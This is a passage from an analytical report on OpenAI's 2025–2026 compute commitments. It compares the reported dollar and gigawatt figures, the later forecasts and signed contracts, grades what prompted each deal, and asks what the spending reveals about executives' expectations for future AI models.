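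| Nvidia letter and Stargate sites, September | 17 | $850 billion | $50 billion |
| Altman's total, October | 30 | $1.4 trillion | $47 billion |

At the January price per gigawatt, 30 gigawatts would have cost $1.5 trillion. The increase came entirely from the extra 20 gigawatts, which would have added $1 trillion at that price, but a slightly lower price reduced the rise to $900 billion. By contrast, from Microsoft's abandoned $100 billion supercomputer to the January pledge, the planned cost grew fivefold while the planned power only doubled.

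The price per gigawatt looks steady partly because of how people made the estimates. The $850 billion that Newsio (2025) reported was 17 gigawatts multiplied by $50 billion. OpenAI gave no capacity when it announced the January pledge but had attached 10 gigawatts to it by July, perhaps by dividing the pledge by the same $50 billion. The January figure was also an investment budget, while Altman described the October one as a cost of ownership. None of this changes the main result, because no plausible difference in definition could explain the increase from 10 gigawatts to 30.

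The longer period matters more and accounts for much of the increase. The January pledge averaged $125 billion a year over four years. Altman's $175 billion a year is only 40 percent higher, although his total is almost three times as large. The comparison is rough because OpenAI would keep paying for some sites long after construction ended.

### The $600 billion forecast

On February 20, 2026, news reports said OpenAI was telling investors to expect roughly $600 billion of spending on compute through 2030. Futurism presented this as a retreat, calling it "well under half" of the original commitment. *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026) also gives the new figure alongside the old one but does not call it a cut. Later figures cover different periods and use different definitions.

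| Reported | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Over $150 billion | 2025–2030 | Computing costs |
| November 2025 | About $1.4 trillion | Eight years | "Commitments" |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Through 2030 | Total compute spending |
| February 2026 | $665 billion | Through 2030 | Training and running models |
| June 2026 | About $665 billion | Not given | Purchase commitments, mostly for compute |
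| July 2026 | About $750 billion | Through 2030 | Computing power |
| September 2026, from a July presentation | About $856 billion | 2026–2030 | Compute and infrastructure |

The February figure stops at 2030, while Altman's eight years run to late 2033. If OpenAI spent the $1.4 trillion evenly from 2026 through 2033, it would spend $875 billion in the first five years. If spending instead started low and rose by an equal step each year as new sites opened, the five-year total would be $583 billion. OpenAI could therefore have given investors a forecast of about $600 billion through 2030 while still planning to spend all $1.4 trillion.

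OpenAI doesn't seem to have cut its planned capacity either. In April 2026 it told investors it planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. When Altman spoke of 30 gigawatts in October, he gave no date, so the newer plan was at least as ambitious. The plan is also affordable on the February forecast. If OpenAI's compute grew by the same percentage every year, from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 30 at the end of 2030, the company would use 52 gigawatt-years over those five years. At $11 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt-year, that would cost between $570 billion and $670 billion.

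There are some signs of a real retreat. OpenAI presented the lower figure as a moderation of its plans (Stan, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, 2026), and Nvidia's planned investment shrank from $100 billion to $30 billion in the same month. But OpenAI also had a good reason to change its presentation without changing its plans. It was preparing for a stock-market listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion (Reuters, *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030, source says*, 2026), and investors can check a five-year forecast against contracts and revenue much more easily than they can check a round number for the next eight years.

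The best earlier figure covering nearly the same years is from September 2025, when OpenAI expected computing costs to exceed $150 billion from 2025 through 2030, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI forecasts $115 billion in spending through 2029* (2025). The February forecast was about four times as high. The true rise was probably smaller, because the September forecast looks out of date or incomplete. OpenAI had already signed the Oracle contract, which alone would require about $170 billion in payments by the end of 2030 if they begin at $30 billion a year in mid-2027 and grow steadily.

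The $115 billion in *OpenAI says spending to rise to $115 billion through 2029* (Wong, 2025) is a different quantity from the $1.4 trillion total. Wong calls it spending, but The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* describes it as cash burn, the amount by which a company's payments exceed its receipts. OpenAI can burn far less cash than it spends because customers' payments cover part of the compute cost.

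### One number with two meanings

The $665 billion figure first appeared in February, when The Information reported that OpenAI expected to spend that much on training and running its models through 2030. Training would take almost $440 billion, or about two-thirds. The gap between the $665 billion and the $600 billion reported the same month may come from rounding, or from costs that only one of the figures includes.

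In June, Dina, also citing The Information, reported that OpenAI had around $665 billion of purchase commitments that did not appear on its balance sheet as debt. This matched the February number, which was a cost forecast. A cost forecast includes compute that a company has not yet ordered, and it stops at a chosen year. Purchase commitments cover only what the company has already agreed to buy, and some may run past 2030. The two numbers could match by coincidence, or someone may have applied the February number to the wrong measure.

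The $665 billion figure is believable as a sum of purchase commitments. The published values of OpenAI's contracts with Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave came to about $710 billion by then, including the $100 billion that OpenAI added to its Amazon contract in February, and OpenAI had already paid some of that. But outsiders could not check the $665 billion in official accounts. The investor newsletter Augment's *OpenAI* pointed out that it came from The Information's review of company statements for the end of March, which were apparently unaudited, and not from a public filing. The filing for a listing that OpenAI announced in June was confidential, CBS News reported.

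### The higher forecasts of July 2026

In July, OpenAI raised its forecast through 2030 from roughly $600 billion to around $750 billion because of new deals with cloud providers, according to Quartz (2026), which cited The Wall Street Journal. Parekh gives the starting figure as $665 billion. The increase is 25 percent from $600 billion and 13 percent from $665 billion. The Journal also reported that cloud spending had become a source of tension between Altman and Friar, in a passage quoted by OODA Loop (2026).

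The largest figure comes from a presentation that OpenAI prepared that month for a computing deal. The presentation put spending on compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion from 2026 through 2030, the Financial Times reported in September. Stan calculates that this is 43 percent above the February figure but warns that the two figures may cover different categories, since OpenAI had described the earlier one only as compute.

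The two forecasts probably cover different costs, since OpenAI is unlikely to have had forecasts $106 billion apart for the same costs in the same month. The larger one may include buildings or equipment that the Journal's figure leaves out. The 25 percent rise is the safer estimate because the Journal's source compared the old and new forecasts directly. OpenAI's plans for compute before 2031 therefore grew between February and July 2026, and by July they were roughly what $1.4 trillion spread evenly would imply.

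Over the same months, OpenAI's forecast of its cash burn for 2026 through 2030 fell, from about $305 billion in May to about $278 billion in July. Stan attributes the drop to partners financing much of the construction, which let OpenAI's spending plans grow without an equal increase in the cash it needed.

### How much was under contract

By November 2025, OpenAI had signed contracts with a face value of about $645 billion, or 46 percent of the $1.4 trillion total. Oracle accounted for $300 billion, Microsoft for $250 billion, Amazon for $38 billion and CoreWeave for $22 billion. The remaining $35 billion or so is what the chips for AMD's first gigawatt would cost.

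But this percentage is right only if Altman counted all those contracts. If his total consisted of the four agreements that add up to 30.5 gigawatts, OpenAI had contracts for just 5.5 gigawatts, or 18 percent. Another 20 gigawatts, about two-thirds of the total, depended on the Nvidia letter and the Broadcom term sheet. The remaining 5 gigawatts were AMD chips that OpenAI could choose not to buy.

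A year later, those two preliminary agreements were only partly firm. Nvidia's plan had shrunk to 5 gigawatts of capacity alongside what Tech Times calls a $30 billion equity stake, and Broadcom had reported a contract for 1.3 of its 10 gigawatts. OpenAI's signed contracts had a face value of $730.4 billion in November 2026, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally by the small financial news site AIStockWire. Most of the increase since the previous November came from the larger Amazon contract. The tally seems to leave out the Ohio campus that OpenAI leased in August, because the contracts with Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave account for all but about $20 billion of the total.

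A signed contract may still allow the customer to leave. AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's $671.5 billion of contracts as non-cancelable, based on the terms in Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing. It classes none of OpenAI's contracts that way, and most of them have no published cancellation terms. That is probably too cautious for OpenAI's commitment to Oracle, because Oracle's chief executive said in 2025 that the contracts in its backlog were noncancelable. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has said what OpenAI would owe if it stopped buying under the $250 billion Azure deal.

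## The steps compared: what came before each one

OpenAI's six steps toward $1.4 trillion ranged from a loose target to signed contracts, and most followed months or years of talks. The table compares the steps and grades four possible triggers for each. "Strong" means the trigger came early enough to prompt the deal and something besides the dates links them, such as a supplier's cash or a shortage the deal would soon ease. "Weak" means the dates fit, but either the trigger explains only part of the deal or nothing else links them. "None" means the trigger came too late or the evidence is against it.

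| | Stargate pledge | CoreWeave rentals, SoftBank round | Oracle contract | Nvidia letter, Stargate sites | AMD and Broadcom chips | Microsoft and Amazon contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made public in 2025 | January 21 | March to September | June 30, customer unnamed | September 22 and 23 | October 6 and 13 | October 28 and November 3 |
| Earliest known date | 2023, plan with Microsoft | February, SoftBank's plans; March 7, first rental | March, talks; June, likely signing | Soon after January 21, Nvidia's first offer | AMD, years earlier; Broadcom, about April 2024 | Microsoft, about late 2024; Amazon, May 2023 |
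| Gigawatts | 10, stated later | About 0.25 for the first rental | 4.5 | 17, of which over 5 were already public | 16 | None stated; perhaps 4.5 |
| Dollars | $500 billion | Up to $22.4 billion of rent; $40 billion raised | Over $300 billion | $850 billion at $50 billion per gigawatt | About $560 billion for chips at $35 billion per gigawatt | $288 billion |
| Firmness | Target | Contracts | Contract | Letter of intent; contract for Oracle's sites | Contract for 1 gigawatt; the rest preliminary or optional | Contracts |
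| New capability | Weak: o3 may have raised the sum | None: GPT-4.5 disappointed | Weak: promising research, no known link | Weak: Altman's claim of better unreleased models | None: Sora 2 came too late | None: no new result fits |
| Revenue and users | Weak: chips were short, but most sites were years off | Strong: months of shortage | Weak: revenue had nearly doubled, but rent starts in 2027 | Weak: fast growth, but first chips due in late 2026 | Weak: fast growth, but first chips due in late 2026 | Amazon strong: chips available at once. Microsoft weak: no delivery dates |
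| A rival's move | Weak: rivals' budgets, xAI's fast building | None: OpenAI also rented from Google | Weak: general pressure; Meta's plans came later | Weak: Altman told staff of a compute race | Weak: Google's cheaper chips were an example | None: Anthropic's deal came too late |
| Need for money | Strong: stalled without Microsoft, resumed with SoftBank | Weak: small sums, SoftBank's cash expected | Strong: Oracle would finance the computers | Strong: Nvidia offered up to $100 billion | AMD strong: offered shares. Broadcom none | Microsoft strong: its consent helped free SoftBank's money. Amazon none |

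The dollar amounts can't be added together because they mix construction budgets, chip prices and rent, and some capacity appears in more than one column.

Some of the early dates come from later reporting on the deals. Jin (2025), in *How Altman Tied Tech's Biggest Players to OpenAI*, writes that Huang had wanted to be the one to unveil a project like Stargate with Altman. Soon after the White House event, Nvidia secretly offered OpenAI a similar project that would have largely cut out SoftBank. AMD's agreement followed years of talks about designing chips for OpenAI, according to Wallstreetcn's *Without hiring investment banks or law firms, OpenAI "independently completed" a transaction* (2025), which summarizes a Financial Times report.

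### Where the grades agree and differ

The need for money gets a strong grade in five of the six steps, for at least one deal in each. Customer demand gets a strong grade only for the CoreWeave and Amazon contracts, which together come to about $60 billion, or 4 percent of the $1.4 trillion. New capability and rivals' moves get no strong grades.

Those two suppliers already rented out Nvidia chips in their own data centers, so they could help with a shortage fairly soon. The larger commitments were mostly for capacity in 2027 or later, so demand from current customers doesn't explain them well. Who would pay for construction mattered much more.

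The Oracle contract is the hardest to grade. The table gives demand a weak grade because OpenAI would pay no rent until 2027, and because Oracle was willing to pay for the computers, which solved a problem that SoftBank had failed to solve all spring. But OpenAI's annualized revenue had nearly doubled from its 2024 level by the time it signed, and both companies attributed the deal to demand. A strong grade would raise the amount that demand explains from $60 billion to $360 billion, more than half the value of OpenAI's signed contracts in November.

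The grades also favor money over capability because financing is better documented, whatever OpenAI's motives were. Financing produces prospectuses, warrants and loan documents, while an impressive test of an unreleased model may never become public. A capability grade of "none" therefore means only that no known result explains the date or size of the deal.

Financing can explain when OpenAI signed its deals, which supplier it chose and sometimes how much it ordered, but only if OpenAI already wanted far more compute than it could afford. It can't explain why OpenAI wanted the compute, because a company that needs cash can buy less.

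### Revenue and users in 2025

OpenAI's revenue more than tripled during the year, and its audience grew more slowly.

| Date | Annualized revenue | Weekly ChatGPT users |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About $6 billion | 300 million |
| February 2025 | | 400 million |
| End of March 2025 | | 500 million |
| June 2025 | $10 billion | |
| End of July 2025 | $12 billion | 700 million |
| October 2025 | | 800 million |
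| December 2025 | Above $20 billion | |

The first and last revenue figures come from Friar. OpenAI had earlier given a figure of $5.5 billion for 2024, so her $6 billion may be rounded up. The July figures come from Muppidi's *OpenAI Hits $12 Billion in Annualized Revenue*. According to TechSpot, OpenAI was taking in nearly $2 billion a month at the end of the year, which would put annualized revenue close to $24 billion.

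Revenue grew steadily, by about 10 percent a month from December to June and about 11 percent from June to July. From July to December, it grew by about 11 percent a month if it ended the year at $20 billion, or about 15 percent if it ended at $24 billion. The number of paying business users grew at a similar pace, from two million in February to three million in June, according to a CNBC report quoted by Willison.

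Growth in weekly users slowed from an average of about 14 percent a month between December and March to 9 percent between March and July and 6 percent between July and October. Revenue kept its pace because OpenAI earned more per user, through subscriptions, business products and sales to developers. OpenAI's commitments grew fastest when user growth was at its slowest that year. Demand may still have been a cause, since each user may have needed more computing, but the number of users alone can't explain the rush of deals.

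Audited accounts show what OpenAI actually earned and spent. Zitron reports revenue of $13.07 billion for 2025, against costs of about $34 billion.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion |
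| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion |

The audited revenue is much lower than $20 billion because it covers the whole year, including the months when OpenAI was smaller. It is reasonably consistent with the annualized figures. If revenue grew steadily between the points in the table, it would total about $11.5 billion for the year, or $12 billion if December was at a $24 billion pace. Some of the remaining difference from the audited figure may be licensing income from Microsoft and large one-time deals, which the June figure excluded.

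OpenAI's 2025 revenue exceeded its internal target, which was $10 billion according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. It also exceeded the $12.7 billion target given in an earlier report. OpenAI's spending per dollar of revenue fell from $3.37 in 2024 to $2.60 in 2025, but its operating loss more than doubled.

The net loss attributed to OpenAI was much larger, at $38.53 billion, mainly because of a $41.55 billion accounting charge related to investors' rights in the company. TechSpot puts the loss without the charge at about $8 billion. But the total net loss, including the part OpenAI assigned to other holders of its capital, was $60.35 billion. Without the charge, that total was $18.8 billion, fairly close to the operating loss.

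Services from Microsoft cost OpenAI $17.2 billion in 2025, about half of its total costs. The $1.4 trillion plan averages $175 billion a year, which is ten times the Microsoft figure and five times OpenAI's total costs in 2025.

The accounts also show how badly OpenAI needed money that fall. It ended the year with just over $50 billion in assets, almost half in cash. SoftBank had made its final payment, $22.5 billion, only five days earlier. Without it, OpenAI would have had perhaps $2 billion or $3 billion in cash, though it may have held other investments it could sell. OpenAI had announced most of its commitments before the payment arrived.

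### Commitments as a multiple of revenue

Critics often compared the commitments with OpenAI's revenue. On an October podcast, the investor Brad Gerstner asked Altman how a company with a reported $13 billion of revenue could commit to $1.4 trillion. Altman replied, "We're doing well more revenue than that" (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*). The audited accounts later showed that $13 billion was right for the calendar year, so his answer makes sense only if he meant annualized revenue.

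Planned spending was higher relative to revenue in January, when the Stargate partners intended to spend $125 billion a year and OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $6 billion.

| | January 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total commitments | $500 billion | $1.4 trillion |
| Period | 4 years | 8 years |
| Average per year | $125 billion | $175 billion |
| Annualized revenue | $6 billion | $20 billion |
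| Yearly average as a multiple of annualized revenue | 21 | 9 |
| Yearly average as a multiple of calendar-year revenue | 34 (2024) | 13 (2025) |
| Total as a multiple of annualized revenue | 83 | 70 |

By either measure of revenue, the yearly multiple fell by more than half during 2025, which weakens the claim that OpenAI's commitments grew faster than its business. The November multiple is slightly too low, because OpenAI didn't reach $20 billion until the end of the year. If revenue grew steadily after July, it was about $17 billion in early November, and the multiple was 10 or 11.

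However, much of the improvement comes from the longer period. The ratio of total commitments to revenue fell only from 83 to 70, so revenue grew just a little faster than commitments, though this still contradicts the claim. The yearly average of $175 billion is also uncertain, because Altman's eight years may not cover all the costs in his total.

A bigger problem is that the January and November figures describe different obligations. The January pledge was a target shared by several partners, and OpenAI was to contribute $19 billion of the first $100 billion. The same share of the full $500 billion would have been $95 billion, or about $24 billion a year, which is 4 times OpenAI's annualized revenue. Altman presented the November total as OpenAI's own commitments, with an annual burden of 9 times revenue. On this basis, the burden relative to revenue more than doubled.

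The true January multiple is probably between 4 and 21. OpenAI was to provide only part of the construction money, but it would also have to rent the finished data centers, and the rent would have to repay the other investors. The partners had not agreed on a rent in January, so a more exact figure isn't possible.

Signed contracts give a clearer comparison because they exclude targets and preliminary deals. At the end of March, the only new contract with a published price was CoreWeave's, worth $11.9 billion, or about twice OpenAI's annualized revenue at the start of the year. The Oracle contract and CoreWeave's May expansion brought the total to about $316 billion by early July, or 32 times revenue. In early November it was $645 billion, also about 32 times revenue. These totals omit OpenAI's older Azure contracts because the companies have not published the value of those contracts.

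On that measure, OpenAI's obligations did grow faster than its business, and almost all of the increase came from one contract in June. From then until November, they grew at about the same rate as revenue. The fall deals with Nvidia and Broadcom, which alarmed critics most, added nothing to the contracted obligations.

Payments under the contracts start low, which makes them easier to afford than these multiples suggest. PitchBook (2026) puts OpenAI's committed compute at $15 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2027 and $80 billion in 2028. The 2026 figure must leave something out, since OpenAI's services from Microsoft alone cost more than that in 2025, but the rise is believable. Another PitchBook (2026) note instead has OpenAI owing Oracle $60 billion a year from 2027, more than the $53 billion of net revenue OpenAI projected for that year. The investor Tunguz also spreads the Oracle contract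 evenly. But both estimates conflict with Oracle's sales forecasts, which suggest payments of about $30 billion in the first year.

If $35 billion is right for 2027, committed compute would take about two-thirds of OpenAI's projected revenue that year. In 2028 it would exceed projected revenue. OpenAI could therefore probably meet its early payments with help from investors, but would have the most difficulty paying about three years after signing.

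### Why so many deals came in the fall

Between September 22 and November 6, OpenAI announced the Nvidia letter, five Stargate sites, the AMD and Broadcom agreements, and the Microsoft and Amazon contracts, and Altman twice put the total at $1.4 trillion. Steady revenue growth can't explain an expansion this large in under seven weeks. At 11 percent a month, revenue would rise by about 17 percent in that time. The same growth rate would have taken OpenAI's plans from the 10 gigawatts pledged in January to about 12, but they reached 30. Even 15 percent a month would have brought them only to between 12 and 13.

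Suppliers don't seem to have been waiting for revenue to reach a level that convinced them OpenAI could pay. Oracle had already signed its contract in June, when annualized revenue was $10 billion, and nothing unusual happened to revenue in September.

OpenAI's talks with its suppliers started at very different times but finished close together, partly because the suppliers were competing with one another. Nvidia's talks stalled in the summer. They revived after news broke that OpenAI was using Google's chips, when Huang called Altman to ask whether it was true, according to Wccftech, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Google competes with OpenAI in AI models, but Nvidia's worry about Google's chips helped OpenAI. AMD also came back to OpenAI. Su "tried again and asked what terms we could reach," according to Wallstreetcn, which reports that chip companies often made the first approach.

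The suppliers could also see that investors rewarded these deals. On four trading days within two months, announcements involving OpenAI added $630 billion to the combined value of Oracle, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to MEXC's *Sam Altman pulls Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, AMD, Broadcom, and SoftBank* (2025), a loose summary of a Wall Street Journal article. Nvidia gained $170 billion in value after announcing that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI.

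AMD gained even more relative to what it offered. Its shares rose 24 percent after the announcement, adding about $64 billion to its value. The shares it had promised OpenAI were worth $26 billion at the pre-deal price, and OpenAI still had to earn them. Broadcom's shares rose 10 percent in a day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Deals With Broadcom, AMD Show How Big AI Market Can Be* (2025), though Broadcom had offered OpenAI no money or stock. Gains like these gave suppliers a good reason to announce large agreements with OpenAI even if nobody had worked out how to pay for them. That helps account for Broadcom's agreement, which the financing explanation does little to explain on its own.

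The rewards can't have started the negotiations, which all began before Oracle's shares jumped in September. But they could have made suppliers more willing to sign quickly and to accept many gigawatts. Investors were also responding to the sales they expected from AI, so the suppliers' enthusiasm depended partly on a wider belief in it.

Altman chose some of the timing himself. On September 23, he wrote in *Abundant Intelligence* that OpenAI would discuss its plans and partners "over the next couple of months" and explain the financing later in the year. He evidently expected several announcements by then. The Nvidia letter had its own deadline, because Altman was about to present the Stargate sites in Abilene and Huang wanted to be included. They finished it hours before Altman's flight, after late-night calls and last-minute changes, according to Newsio's *Altman, Huang and the last-minute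 negotiations* (2025). Without that deadline, the letter might have come out weeks later.

OpenAI could work that fast because its negotiators, as Wallstreetcn describes, settled the technical side of the chip deals first and put off many of the financial details. The Nvidia deal had at least a financial outline. Nvidia would first buy $10 billion of OpenAI shares at a $500 billion valuation, within about a month of a final agreement, and would then make nine more investments of $10 billion as capacity opened, each at OpenAI's valuation at the time, Newsio reports. OpenAI would therefore have received the first payment before any of the new chips were running. But the payments depended on a final agreement, which the companies never completed in its original form.

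The size of the deals also makes more sense if suppliers set the limits. Altman told employees that OpenAI planned to reach 250 gigawatts by 2033, at a cost of $10 trillion, MEXC reports. A company with that goal would accept almost any amount a supplier offered. Nvidia's 10-gigawatt figure may have come from Stargate, since Nvidia first offered to do a similar project and Stargate's partners had used the same figure in their pledge.

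The Microsoft and Amazon contracts came in the same seven weeks because they depended on OpenAI's restructuring. They would probably have come in late October or November even if no chip company had signed anything.

Later events support treating the two groups separately. Only part of the Nvidia and Broadcom plans became firm. In contrast, the Azure purchase apparently stayed mostly in place, and OpenAI enlarged its contract with Amazon, the fall deal best explained by customer demand.

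## What the sequence shows about beliefs

Financing explains much about when OpenAI signed its deals, but its executives also had to want the compute. Altman gave his reasons on October 8, 2025, two days after the AMD announcement, in *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, an interview with two partners at the venture capital firm a16z. He said it was time for "a very aggressive infrastructure bet" and that he had never been more confident in OpenAI's research plans or in the economic value of the resulting models.

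Ben Horowitz, the firm's co-founder, suggested that Altman wouldn't go so far if today's model were all he would ever have. Altman agreed, saying "No, definitely not". He said OpenAI would still expand because it saw demand it couldn't serve, but it "would not be going this aggressive if all we had was today's model". He added that OpenAI gets to see a year or two ahead.

Altman's answer to Horowitz is the clearest statement from anyone at OpenAI that expecting better models enlarged the commitments. Horowitz suggested the idea, and Altman didn't say how much OpenAI would have ordered without that expectation. But Altman conceded that existing demand didn't justify the plans, and a chief executive who only wanted to reassure investors would probably have avoided saying so.

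### Research, revenue and the ability to raise money

In his other explanations that fall, Altman gave different weights to research, customers and money. At the Nvidia announcement in September, he told NVIDIA that compute was the fuel to "drive better models, drive revenue, drive everything", a reason that could justify any purchase. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, published on the same day as the a16z interview, he called the plans a "company scale bet" and said he was making it because he was optimistic about research. But he also said it was "brutally difficult" to build enough to serve OpenAI's existing demand.

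On the October 28 livestream, OpenAI (2025) gave its most detailed account of its research goals. Yet when Altman explained why he was comfortable with $1.4 trillion, he cited revenue growth and "our ability to raise capital". He mentioned the research only afterwards, as a reason OpenAI might need much more. In his post on X the next day, he cited growth in model capability and revenue, but not the ability to raise capital.

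The spoken version fits the timing of the announcement better. The Sunday Times (2025) noted that OpenAI had just reached a deal with Microsoft that removed limits on how it could raise money.

Three days after the livestream, Altman told the investor Brad Gerstner on a podcast that OpenAI was "taking a forward bet" on steep revenue growth. According to Ma, Altman expected the growth to come from ChatGPT, an AI cloud business, consumer devices and AI that automates science. When Gerstner suggested revenue of $100 billion by 2028 or 2029, Altman interrupted to ask, "How about '27?" Nadella, who was also on the podcast, said OpenAI had beaten every business plan he had seen from it. He had seen plans that outsiders had not, though he also had an interest in OpenAI's success as chief executive of Microsoft, which held a 27 percent stake.

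Malay Mail (2025) reports that Altman expected unreleased devices, robotics and scientific discovery to drive OpenAI's revenue to hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. OpenAI couldn't earn much from scientific discovery with the models it had in 2025, so the belief in revenue is hard to separate from a belief in better models.

Altman's remark about seeing a year or two ahead described a forecast, not a far better model that OpenAI already had. When a viewer of the livestream asked how far OpenAI's internal models were ahead of its public ones, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said he expected rapid progress but that OpenAI wasn't withholding anything "extremely crazy". Altman explained that OpenAI had many separate advances and could predict fairly well what they would do together. His August claim that OpenAI had better models it lacked the capacity to offer therefore probably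 referred to modest improvements.

### From commitments to beliefs

Executives' statements are weak evidence when the speaker is raising money. Their commitments might be better evidence, because a company can't sign contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars as easily as it can sound confident. The argument would run like this:

1. OpenAI's commitments were costly.
2. A company accepts a large cost only if its leaders believe it will pay off.
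3. OpenAI's leaders believed it would pay off because of future models.
4. The size and timing of the commitments therefore show when they expected those models.

### What OpenAI stood to lose

The commitments were less costly than $1.4 trillion suggests. At most, under half of the total was under contract, and OpenAI could walk away from a letter of intent at little expense. Partners such as Oracle paid for construction. Friar wrote that OpenAI structured its deals to avoid "locking in more of the future than the market has earned". In December, Altman told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win*, that there were checkpoints along the way and some flexibility if OpenAI's timing was a little off.

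OpenAI's owners also can't lose more than their shares are worth. Investors valued the company at $500 billion in October 2025, little more than a third of its commitments. If it failed, landlords, lenders and chipmakers would bear any losses beyond that $500 billion. Committing $1.4 trillion therefore put hardly more of the owners' money at risk than committing $700 billion would have. Altman accepted that OpenAI might fail, writing in November that "we should fail" if it made mistakes it couldn't fix.

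OpenAI had also promised more than it could pay for. In late November, HSBC estimated that the company would still be unprofitable in 2030 and needed another $207 billion for its growth plans (Lichtenberg, 2025, *OpenAI won't make money by 2030*). OpenAI's executives either expected much higher revenue than HSBC did or expected someone else to cover the difference.

The signed contracts are much better evidence of what anyone believed than the $1.4 trillion total, much of which is preliminary. The Oracle contract alone was worth more than half of OpenAI's market value in October, and OpenAI owes the rent whether or not customers arrive. A company that expected demand to level off would have been foolish to sign it.

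### How confident a large bet has to be

A company's leaders can make a bet that could ruin it without thinking they will probably win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI would be worth $500 billion if it stayed small. If it bought the compute, it would be worth $3 trillion if the bet succeeded and nothing if it failed. The purchase would break even at a one-in-six chance of success. Altman told Stratechery that his training as an investor taught him to allocate capital where growth can be exponential, and venture investors routinely accept odds like these.

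Altman also wrote in his November 6 post, quoted by CIOL (2025), that having too little compute was a more serious and more likely risk for OpenAI than having too much. A company that takes this view will order more compute than it expects to need, so OpenAI's orders may overstate the demand its executives expected.

Sounding confident also helped OpenAI. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman said that deals had become faster to negotiate because more of the world wanted to work with OpenAI. Suppliers and lenders would have been much less eager if he had talked about one-in-six odds. The company's reasons also changed with its audience. In a 2026 memo to investors, OpenAI presented its larger supply of compute as an advantage over Anthropic, according to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic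 to Investors*.

The best evidence that Altman was sincere is that he clearly wanted huge amounts of compute before he had the 2025 deals to justify. He told Stratechery that OpenAI had written down its strategy about two and a half years earlier, around the spring of 2023, and had been thinking about the infrastructure for a long time. This is his own recollection, but other evidence supports it. OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a $100 billion supercomputer in 2023, and Altman was seeking trillions of dollars for chip factories by early 2024.

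But Altman said the strategy followed two surprises, neither of them a research result: ChatGPT had done far better than he expected, and large technology companies had responded badly. By his account, the infrastructure plan began at least partly as a response to customers and rivals.

### Whether today's models could pay the rent

Altman's strongest evidence of existing demand came from the days after GPT-5's release in August 2025. Traffic from developers doubled within 48 hours, and OpenAI ran short of capacity, according to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025). He also said OpenAI made a profit on running its models and would be "a very profitable company" if it didn't have to train new ones. If so, it could rent more chips to serve existing customers even if it didn't expect models to improve.

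The audited accounts only partly support him. OpenAI's 2025 revenue comfortably exceeded the direct cost of providing its services, but after sales, marketing and administrative costs, it would have lost about $1.7 billion even with no research spending.

According to Friar's figures, OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2025 and annualized revenue of just over $20 billion, or about $10.5 billion per gigawatt. The ratio was almost the same in 2023 and 2024. At that rate, 30 gigawatts would bring in about $315 billion a year, which matches Altman's forecast of hundreds of billions by 2030. Reaching 30 gigawatts by the end of 2030 would require compute to grow about 74 percent a year, which is slower than the tripling each year since 2023.

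So OpenAI could have arrived at the plan by extending two trends, without assuming anything about AGI. But at those rates, the plan would lose money. Rent on later sites would be about $11 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt, so 30 gigawatts would cost $330 billion to $390 billion a year, more than the revenue they would bring in. To make a profit, OpenAI would have to earn more per gigawatt than it did in 2025 or pay much less.

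Better models are one way to raise revenue per gigawatt, because customers pay more for AI that can do more. This supports Altman's statement that today's model alone wouldn't justify the plans. But newer chips would also raise revenue per gigawatt, because they do more computing per watt. Altman also hoped to cut the five-year cost of a gigawatt to $20 billion, or $4 billion a year. At that price, even 2025 revenue would cover the rent more than twice over.

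By December, Altman was less insistent that the plans depended on new models. He told Kantrowitz that he would happily bet the company on models getting much better. But he also thought that if progress stopped at GPT-5.2, the newest release, OpenAI could still get a huge amount of additional value from it, because most people had barely begun to use what it could do. He didn't say that GPT-5.2 alone would pay for 30 gigawatts, so this doesn't contradict his October answer, but it makes existing models a larger part of the case for the plans.

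Altman told a16z that when chips are short, OpenAI almost always gives them to research before products. The usage limits that customers hit in 2025 were therefore evidence of demand, but they also resulted partly from OpenAI's decision to invest in future models.

### Amodei's earlier date and smaller orders

The size of a compute commitment doesn't reveal when the company making it expects powerful AI. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he expected a "country of geniuses" in a data center, meaning AI as capable as a large population of brilliant people, in 2026 or perhaps 2027. He called this a hunch that could be off by a year or two. Yet he thought Anthropic was spending somewhat less on compute than some competitors.

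His reasoning started from Anthropic's annualized revenue, which had grown about tenfold each year and stood at around $10 billion at the start of 2026. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion a year later. Data centers take a year or two to build and reserve (Fortune, 2026), so Anthropic would have to order compute now to be ready. But if it ordered $1 trillion a year of compute and revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". The same would happen if he was right about the growth but off by a year on the timing.

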